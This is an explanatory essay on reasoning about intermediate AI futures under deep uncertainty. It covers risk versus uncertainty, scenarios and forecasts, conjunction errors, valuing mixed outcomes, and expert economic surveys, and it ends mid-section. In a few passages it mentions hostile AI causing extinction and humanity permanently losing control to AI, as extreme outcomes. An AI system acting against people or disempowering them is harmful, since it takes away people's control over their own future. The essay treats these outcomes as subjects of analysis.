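# Reasoning about intermediate AI futures under deep uncertainty

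## What are intermediate AI futures, and what is deep uncertainty?

An intermediate AI future is an outcome in which artificial intelligence has large effects, good and bad, without producing either utopia or a global catastrophe. Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant part of the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how good each would be. Governments, companies and trade unions preparing for an intermediate AI future usually face deep uncertainty. Methods for preparing under these conditions come from AI research and from older fields such as economics, policy analysis and futures studies.

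In one such future, set in the late 2030s, AI systems do most of the office work that people used to do remotely, such as processing insurance claims, drafting contracts and maintaining software. Medicine advances quickly, and several cancers that used to kill within a year have become chronic conditions. Many workers have lost bargaining power because employers can hand their work to software rather than meet a wage demand. A claims handler who kept her job now checks the output of forty AI agents, for less than she earned ten years earlier. Elections take place on schedule, and governments sometimes lose them. Markets still set prices, courts still enforce contracts, and people disagree about whether life has improved.

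In their 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe two extreme futures and three milder ones between them. In the utopian extreme, "Singularia", AI systems improve themselves without needing human data or hardware, develop new science, and give people unlimited material abundance. In the catastrophic one, "Paperclipalypse", equally independent AI systems are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity goes extinct. In "AI-Fizzle", the first of the milder worlds, progress stalls and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but far below the early hopes. In "Futurama", AI is a tool that brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, with a large net benefit. In "AI-Dystopia", a revolution of the same size brings mass surveillance and heavy job losses, and enriches a tiny elite.

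The boundaries of the intermediate range are a matter of convention. AI-Fizzle arguably falls below it, since its effects, good and bad, are limited. AI-Dystopia sits near the other edge. A surveillance state that lasts twenty years in some countries could fall within the range, but many people would count a permanent worldwide one as a global catastrophe even if nobody died. An AI-assisted epidemic that kills a million people but leaves the world's institutions standing is also hard to classify. An analyst has to define the boundaries before claiming that an outcome is intermediate, or that intermediate outcomes are likely.

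### Three senses of "intermediate"

"Intermediate" can describe how capable the AI is, how much it changes society, or how good the result is, and writers easily shift between these meanings. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) defines "medium" futures mostly by capability, as ones where AI has large effects but stays short of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It notes that "low", "medium" and "high" are not standard terms.

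A technology's social impact can lag far behind its capability because diffusion, its spread into actual use, takes time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the policy research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three stages with separate timelines. Forecasts depend heavily on which stage is being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Both forecasts are now old, and changes in wording alone can shift such answers by ten or fifteen years, but that would not account for a gap of 69 years.

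How much AI changes the world also does not determine whether the result is good. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak point out that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as some people today see a world economy that has lifted billions out of poverty and others see one of persistent inequality. When John Preskill asked in the comments where a world in which everybody becomes a cyborg would fit, Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

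So very capable AI may still have a mixed outcome. Another commenter, Malcolm S, thought the list lacked this case, in which a civilisation changes dramatically and fairly quickly, with such a mixture of good and bad that whether the result is good overall is a matter of opinion. His model was *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy run by emulated human brains, which would be a very advanced technology. The definition of an intermediate future given above follows this usage, since it concerns effects and their value and leaves open how capable the AI is.

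### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished between "risk" and "uncertainty", which are close to synonyms in everyday speech. He reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where it is not known, usually because the situation is so unusual that no group of similar instances exists.

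A fair die is the purest case of risk, since anyone can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. For most business risks, the chances have to be estimated from records instead. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of the champagne trade, where some bottles burst but the proportion is nearly constant. If three bottles in every hundred burst, a producer who wants 9,700 sound bottles fills 10,000 and adds the loss to the price, without needing to know which ones will burst. Fire insurance does the same for buildings by pooling many owners, so that a loss that would ruin one owner becomes a regular cost for all.

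Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large commitment to expand his works. He can calculate costs and demand, but he has no record of many similar expansions. He will still have a feeling about his chances and may express it as a probability, but that number won't be based on a group of similar cases. Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He allowed that no situation is wholly unique, and that one can sometimes group a person's past judgements, even about very different situations, to learn how far to trust the next one. He also conceded that the distinction makes no practical difference to someone facing one isolated decision, because that person acts on the estimate either way.

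Deep uncertainty is a broader idea, and it came out of work on long-range policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
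3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight's uncertainty mainly concerns the second item, while the first and third go beyond it. The words "cannot agree on" also add a social element that his definition lacks, because a dispute among well-informed people can be enough for deep uncertainty, even if each of them privately feels sure. Definitions vary somewhat. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lists "severe", "extreme" and "great" uncertainty as rival names, and its definition also covers doubt about which actions are available, now or in the future.

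Climate policy is the standard example of deep uncertainty. The effects of a carbon tax adopted today depend on how the atmosphere, the energy industry and politics change over several decades, and people disagree about how much present cost a later benefit justifies. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that pursuing better predictions can be counterproductive on such problems and recommends robust decision making, which tests policies against many plausible futures instead of fitting them to one forecast.

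A hypothetical case shows how deep uncertainty affects an ordinary calculation. A city council is deciding whether to build a training college for office workers whose jobs AI may take. Standard decision theory, as Helgeson describes it, starts with a table that has the available actions as rows, the possible states of the world as columns, and a value for each combination.

| | Office jobs shrink fast | Office jobs shrink slowly |
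|---|---|---|
| Build the college | 60 | 40 |
| Do not build | 10 | 70 |

The council should then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the value of the outcome in each state by that state's probability and adding the results. One adviser puts the chance of fast job loss at 20 per cent. Building then scores 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44, while not building scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 58, so the council should keep its money. A second adviser puts the chance at 60 per cent, which changes the scores to 52 for building and 34 for not building. Building scores higher if the chance is above 37.5 per cent, but the council has no record of past AI revolutions from which to judge whether it is.

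That is a disagreement about probabilities. A councillor who thinks mass unemployment is far worse than her colleagues do might replace the 10 in the table with −80. Building then wins by 44 to 40 even on the first adviser's figure. This disagreement is about values, so better forecasts would not settle it. A third adviser might reject the table itself, arguing that the number of office jobs may hold up while pay collapses, because AI lets almost anyone do them. Neither column describes that future, and the council has no agreed model for adding one that does. With all three disagreements unresolved, the council can still do the arithmetic correctly but can't use it to decide.

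### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, usually offered without a probability. It may be a long narrative with dates or a single run of a computer model. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios meant to be used together. A forecast gives the probability of a specified event or value by a specified date, so that people can check it later. "There is a 30 per cent chance that unemployment in the United States will exceed 8 per cent in December 2030" is a forecast. The story of the claims handler is a scenario, and no single event would prove it right or wrong.

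One document often contains both a story and a forecast. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues say that their season-by-season story is meant to illustrate a plausible future, and they expect to be wrong about details and very probably about larger matters. Yet they also write that at least a medium future within five to ten years is "nearly certain". That claim is close to a forecast, though no one could score it without first defining a medium future. A reader can reject the forecast and still learn from the story, or vice versa.

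A plan sets out what somebody intends to do or should do. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a scenario that describes the rapid rise of AI coding agents. The group's later document, Plan A, recommends a course of action. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, calls it a wish list and a road map, with the best course the group could devise and an account of what would follow if people took it. The objection that governments will never adopt Plan A is about its prospects and doesn't settle whether they should adopt it.

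People can plan without agreeing on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners argue about how probable a contingency is but still prepare for it if it is plausible, consequential and requires preparation. Even with identical forecasts, a government official and a venture capitalist may act differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. Forecasts also tend to omit what planners most want to know. An official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. A conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event or scenario has occurred, can help. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability of high unemployment both with and without a new college.

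Futures studies also has terms for different classes of ideas about the future. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) arranges these classes as a cone that widens from the present.

- *Possible* futures might happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. His example is warp drive.
- *Plausible* futures could happen given the current understanding of physical laws and social processes.
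- *Probable* futures are likely to happen, usually on the basis of current trends.
- *Preferable*, or preferred, futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen.

Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is possible. Calling a future plausible does not mean it is likely, since one with a 3 per cent chance may be entirely plausible. Preferred futures can fall inside or outside any of these categories, because people may want futures that are likely or ones that look absurd.

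These classes record people's judgements at a given moment, and those judgements change. Voros's stock example is the 1969 Moon landing, an idea that went from preposterous to expected and then into history. Judgements also differ between people, so two researchers can accept all four definitions and still disagree about whether Singularia is plausible or merely possible. John Verdon criticised the class of probable futures in a comment on the page. He argued that one can determine a probability only when the range of outcomes is known in advance, as with a die, and that consultants tend to pull such numbers "out of thin air". His objection is close to Knight's point, and it counts against false precision more than against probabilities as such, since a person who has to act will rely on some estimate whether or not anyone writes it down.

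### Where AI stands in late 2026

Any scenario written now starts from AI that is very strong but uneven. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), the company's newest models settled two open questions about black holes, produced complete designs for three working electronic devices, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. On the same day, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined here as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, and that even within it the model falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Hong (2026),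 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and that none of the six met its standard for an employee.

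## Why are intermediate outcomes harder to reason about than extremes?

Intermediate outcomes are harder to reason about partly because there are so many of them. Aaronson and Barak covered each extreme with a single world but needed three for the range between them, and commenters still found cases the list left out. People also misjudge the probability of detailed stories, mixed results are hard to value, and people react to events in ways that change what happens next. But extreme futures have their own problems, and for some purposes an intermediate future is easier to study.

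### Too many combinations

Suppose an analyst picks six critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important to the outcome and very hard to predict, such as how reliably developers control their AI systems, how widely income is shared, how well governments regulate, whether the great powers cooperate, how secure computer networks are, and how much medicine improves. If each factor has five levels from very bad to very good, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. One is best on all six factors and one is worst on all six, which leaves 15,623 in between. Spending ten minutes on each of these would take about 2,600 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

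Narrowing the range to "evenly mixed" futures doesn't help much. If the levels are scored from −2 to +2, the six scores add up to zero in 1,751 combinations. One has excellent medicine and insecure networks, another has the reverse, and a policy that suits the first may be useless in the second. Experts run into this problem when they answer surveys. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts about computers that might be conscious, notes that participants had to consider several scenarios, some branching, which often implied very different answers to the same question.

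The combinations are not all equally likely, however. Some are impossible, and analysts can remove them through morphological analysis. The factors may also move together. If all six were independent and every level equally likely, the chance of landing on either uniform extreme would be 2 in 15,625. If the first factor were random but each of the other five had an 80 per cent chance of matching it, the chance would be 0.4 × 0.8⁵, or about 13 per cent. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents an extreme version of this idea. It argues that AI progress will either slow down or lead to a superintelligence that makes the future radically strange, with no plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues.

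In this count, an outcome is also extreme only if every factor is extreme, although a single failure may be enough to make it so. If AI systems kill everybody, the outcome is extreme however fairly income was shared beforehand. Suppose the worst level on any one of the six factors would cause a catastrophe. Only 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations would then avoid catastrophe, and the other 11,529, about 74 per cent, would not. The combination count is therefore most useful for results that combine many factors, such as living standards, and of little use where a single failure can determine the outcome.

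### Detailed stories are improbable but persuasive

Most stories about the future require several things to happen in turn. Suppose a story of an intermediate future has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so it is probably false even though each step is likely.

Intermediate futures can still be likely as a class, even if each specific story about one is improbable. If there are 600 such stories, no two of which can both be true, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance, then together they have a 60 per cent chance. A critic who correctly called each one improbable would still be wrong to conclude that the future will be extreme. For the same reason, Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues could, without contradicting themselves, call at least a medium future nearly certain while expecting their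 own story to be wrong in its details.

The arithmetic rests on the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that the probability of two things both happening cannot be higher than the probability that either one happens. People break this rule easily. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

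The psychologists changed "bank teller" to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case students had taken it to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". In a new group, 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When other students chose which statement to bet on for a possible $10, 56 per cent made the mistake. The share fell to 36 per cent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability partly by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

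Two further experiments concerned forecasts. In April 1982, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that would drown as many. The average answers (geometric means) were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, took a similar test. Those asked about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 put the chance at 0.14 per cent. Those asked about both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations put the chance at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

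Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The longer version supplied a cause, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the break in relations would be if Russia invaded, then fail to adjust enough for how unlikely the invasion is. But we can't tell from the numbers which group was further from the truth. The people who saw the short version may have given estimates that were too low because they never thought of Poland. A detailed scenario can therefore bring a neglected danger to mind and also make it look likelier than it is. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios help stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probabilities. They also designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make such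 errors in ordinary life.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error considerably. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When the survey instead covered 100 men and students estimated how many were in each group, 25 per cent made the error. That fell to 11 per cent when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could use this method by imagining 100 futures and counting those in which unemployment rises, then those in which it rises because of AI. These experiments did not test the method on events decades away.

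Tversky and Kahneman also describe a tendency to overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, compared with an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An intermediate future can come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. People may therefore overestimate the probability of one detailed account of an intermediate future and underestimate the probability of intermediate futures as a whole.

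Multiplying probabilities can mislead too. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one form of this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent. Yudkowsky identifies three errors that lead to such results:

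- People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than he seemed beforehand.
- They overlook other routes to the same end.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

The first error could be large in the ten-step story. If success at the first step shows that the later steps are more likely than they seemed, the other nine might each have a 95 per cent chance, and the whole story would have a 50 per cent chance instead of 11. The second error affects the estimate for the destination more than the estimate for the story. If half of all failures leave another way to reach the next stage, each stage has a 90 per cent chance and the destination has a 35 per cent chance, while the original route still has an 11 per cent chance.

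Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. The errors come from the probabilities people put in, not from multiplying them.

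Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, points out that adding up routes can lead to the opposite error. If thirty separate routes lead to an intermediate future and each has a 1 per cent chance, the total is 30 per cent. An analyst who overestimates each route by just two percentage points gets 90 per cent. One check is to estimate the extremes separately. Someone who gives utopia 15 per cent and catastrophe 15 per cent has only 70 per cent left for everything else, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

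### Mixed results are hard to value

Intermediate futures are harder to evaluate than extinction because they have winners and losers, whose interests somebody has to weigh against each other. Extinction is bad however it comes about, so *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers deliberate and accidental ways that most or all people could die, does not need to establish that each outcome is bad. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) values scenarios ranging from great abundance to extinction by their effect on human welfare, and finds that reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth paying for even if the risk is low. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore agree on the direction of policy, which is seldom possible for intermediate futures.

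If AI raises the pay of ninety people from £30,000 to £32,000 and cuts the pay of ten others from £30,000 to £15,000, the group's total income rises by £30,000, so by that measure the group is better off. Economists often prefer to add up the logarithms of incomes, so that halving one person's income cancels out doubling another's. By that measure the change is 90 × ln(32/30) + 10 × ln(15/30) = 5.8 − 6.9 = −1.1, and the group is worse off. The ninety could compensate the ten in full for about £1,667 each and still be £333 ahead. Whether AI has made the group better off depends on the measure and on whether the winners actually pay.

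Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, describes a real case of this kind. By her calculation, the United States lost roughly 8 million manufacturing jobs over about three decades, while the economy added more than five times as many other jobs. Trade with China made goods cheaper, and living standards rose nationally, but many of the factory workers lost stable, unionised careers and found only lower-paid, precarious service work. Kinder links their losses to opioid addiction, family breakdown and the rise of populism. Americans have known the totals for years but still disagree about whether the change was worth it.

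Income is also one of the easier things to compare. In the late-2030s future described earlier, some cancer patients live years longer, but many workers lose bargaining power. A person who knew every fact about that future would still have to decide how many extra years of life make up for a given loss of bargaining power.

### People react, and forecasts are part of what they react to

In an intermediate future, voters, courts and investors still respond to what AI does, so the analyst has to predict their responses too. Extinction leaves nobody to respond, and descriptions of utopia usually stop once the problems are solved.

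A published forecast can set off such a response. Suppose AI would eliminate 12 per cent of a country's office jobs by 2030 if nobody responded. Suppose also that students change courses, unions bargain and ministers pass laws in response to a well-known forecast, and that this prevents half a percentage point of job losses for every point forecast. A forecast of F per cent then leads to losses of 12 − F/2 per cent. If a forecaster ignores the reaction and publishes 12 per cent, losses turn out to be 6 per cent. The only forecast that comes true is 8 per cent, since 12 − 8/2 = 8. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will respond, which may be harder to estimate than the effect of the technology.

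Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology plans, and companies, investors and governments coordinated around it. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that did not keep up with the predicted rate would fall behind its competitors. In AI, optimistic forecasts may attract money and talent and so speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. The forecasters and the laboratories also share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

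Political opposition can counteract a trend in a similar way. Kinder expects displaced lawyers and consultants to produce a much quicker backlash than factory workers did, because they vote at high rates, know how to organise, and are often neighbours or relatives of lawmakers. Job losses have not yet been large enough to test her prediction. If she is right, a forecast that leaves out the political response could describe the technology correctly and still get employment wrong.

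Intermediate futures are harder to describe partly because people keep reacting to them. Someone describing an intermediate future in 2040 has to allow for what people did about it in 2035, while someone describing extinction or a finished utopia can ignore further reactions once the world gets there. Reactions do still affect whether the world reaches an extreme. For example, a warning of catastrophe may lead to safety work that prevents it, and the warning may then look foolish.

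### Technology and society move at different speeds

An intermediate period can look revolutionary and uneventful at the same time because capability, deployment and social change have separate timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In the fifteen years between, laboratory results would show dramatic progress while employment figures changed little.

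The length of that gap is uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment. If a capability arrives between 2028 and 2035 and its social effects follow 3 to 30 years later, those effects could begin at any time from 2031 to 2065. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the lag.

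People who use AI every day can misjudge how much difference it makes. Sarma and colleagues review a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The error in the developers' estimates is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

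Uneven abilities make partial progress even harder to interpret. Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" when a system does expert work on one task and fails at another that people find no harder. The late-2026 models described earlier fit that pattern. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent.

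If AI instantly does 80 per cent of the work in a job and a person does the rest at the old speed, that person can produce five times as much as before. At 95 per cent, output is twenty times as high. At 100 per cent, nobody is needed for the job. Automating the first 80 per cent may therefore affect employment less than automating the last 5 per cent, which may take a long time. Kinder makes a similar point about physical work at airports. Someone has to load bags, push wheelchairs, calm passengers after a cancellation and unblock toilets, and she doubts that most airport jobs will disappear within ten years.

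This problem doesn't arise in Singularia and Paperclipalypse, where AI is assumed to be able to do everything. An analyst of an intermediate future has to say which tasks AI still can't do in a given year and whether those tasks delay the rest.

### Do vivid endings crowd out the middle?

People often say that utopia and doom take up too much of the discussion about AI. That is plausible, because both are easy to picture and give their supporters something to demand. An essay in Quartz argues that extreme narratives survive because they justify extreme responses, such as heavily funding AI laboratories or exempting them from oversight, whereas the "boring middle" justifies only careful work. The essay is an opinion piece and includes no data on how much attention each kind of future gets.

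*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) comes closer to providing evidence. It compares three texts: a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological growth, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three outlooks treat the course of AI as settled and narrow policy debate to extreme scenarios. But three manifestos cannot show what governments or the public focus on, and manifestos tend to take strong positions anyway. The paper's reading of the DAIR text also fits poorly with the conclusion that all three treat AI's course as settled, because it finds that DAIR treats AI as something people can reshape or reject.

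There may also be a bias against considering extremes. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", which for many organisations would mean a mild version of the present. Public debate could focus on the extremes while official plans leave them out. Someone could test this by coding a random sample of news reports and government plans by the futures they discuss. Without such a count, there is little evidence that vivid extremes draw attention away from intermediate outcomes.

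### Are the extremes really easier?

Extreme futures look simple partly because people describe them briefly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints that includes irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and argues that the number of deaths cannot measure their severity. People who have permanently lost control of their future to AI may all be alive and comfortable, while a war that kills a billion people may leave a civilisation able to recover. Ranking those two outcomes requires the same kind of value judgement as ranking two mixed futures. The routes to catastrophe also vary. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog *Windows on Theory*, looks for several scenarios in which the arrival of AGI goes very badly.

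Utopia is no better defined. Andreessen hopes for endless growth in intelligence and energy, perhaps spreading to other stars. DAIR hopes for a society in which communities can refuse a harmful technology even when it works. As Oldenburg and Papyshev describe them, the two visions differ on who should hold power and what progress is for, so one group could easily resist the other's utopia. The ten-step arithmetic would also apply to a detailed account of utopia or extinction, because adding detail to any story can lower its probability but never raise it. This conjunction rule seems to count against intermediate futures mainly because people tend to ask for a full account of them but accept a one-line account of an extreme.

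Predictions about the extremes also have no track record. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check who was good at predicting it, let alone what comes after it. Human extinction could never provide a track record, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AGI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past failed ones.

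Intermediate outcomes in the next few years can be measured. Governments publish employment and wage figures, researchers can run trials of AI tools, and forecasts for 2028 can be checked in 2028. History also helps. Electrification suggests that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, and the decline of American manufacturing suggests that national gains can hide severe local losses. Neither is a close match, since AI can be distributed over the internet and may compete for lawyers' jobs. But even a rough analogy gives analysts a starting range and a reason to revise it, which they lack for a world run by superintelligence.

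The advantage shrinks for more distant dates. An analyst forecasting office employment in 2028 can extend a known trend and expect to be corrected soon. For 2050, the same analyst has to guess at several rounds of political reaction and at abilities that no system has yet shown, then wait more than twenty years to learn whether the forecast was right. An intermediate future that far away is about as hard to forecast as an extreme one. It also remains harder to describe and to value, because the description has to include who earns what, who governs and who has been compensated. An account of extinction can leave these out, but they are the main things a government preparing for an intermediate future needs to know.

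## How likely are intermediate outcomes, and could they last?

Experts in three surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly expect AI to have large effects over the next few decades, and few of their central forecasts describe utopia or catastrophe. They answered questions about growth, jobs, political power and the size of AI's impact, mostly for dates between 2030 and 2050, but were not asked how likely an intermediate future is. There are only conflicting arguments about whether an intermediate world could last much beyond 2050.

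### What economists and AI experts forecast

The most detailed figures come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. Participants read three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

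- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
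- In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and can write a prize-winning book and negotiate the contract for it.

The scenarios concern only capability, so an ability counted if AI could match people on cost and reliability, even if regulation or habit kept anyone from using it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The superforecasters leaned slightly more towards slow progress, giving it 45 per cent and rapid progress 13 per cent.

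Participants then made conditional forecasts for each scenario, along with forecasts that took everything into account. These are the economists' median answers for the United States:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
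| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

The unemployment figures change little, partly because they leave out people who have stopped looking for work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, changes more. It was 62 per cent in February 2026, and the economists expect it to be about 58 per cent in 2050, or 55 per cent if AI progress is rapid. With participation at 62 per cent and unemployment at 5 per cent, about 59 in every 100 adults have a job. That number falls to about 52 if participation drops to 55 per cent and unemployment rises to 6 per cent.

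Part of that fall would be due to the ageing of the population rather than AI. The economists expect 59.2 per cent participation in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute to AI only the 4.2-point difference between that figure and 55 per cent. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

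In the rapid scenario, the economists also expect growth to reach 3.5 per cent a year by the late 2040s, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth, up from 71 per cent in 2023. Each of these figures has a precedent. American growth averaged about 4 per cent from 1951 to 1973, participation was below 60 per cent in the 1960s, and wealth was as concentrated in the late 1930s. Average life satisfaction, which people rate on a ladder-shaped scale, would fall from 6.7 to 6.5. The economists' central forecast for the fastest AI progress they were asked to imagine thus closely fits the definition of an intermediate future, with higher incomes, faster growth, ten million fewer jobs, much greater inequality and slightly lower life satisfaction.

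Their reasons had more to do with the economy than with AI. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. AI experts expected faster growth, at 5.3 per cent by the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, but no group's median came near the 30 per cent a year that some writers on AI and growth consider possible.

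The range around the medians is wide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, gives the economists' 80 per cent range for labour force participation in 2050 after rapid progress as 45.5 to 61 per cent. The bottom of that range would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

The survey's results also call for caution. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and their final analysis included 121, or about 2.5 per cent. Only two were among the famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had hoped to recruit. The survey pages displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers towards past trends. The survey ended months before the late-2026 models described earlier. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 already gave the rapid scenario more weight, although its economic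 forecasts were little different.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Forecasts of growth could differ because people expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooling the distributions, and splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For growth in the years to 2030, the variance has four parts:

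- 78.7 per cent is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario. Someone who knew that AI progress would be rapid would still not know whether growth would be 2 per cent or 5.
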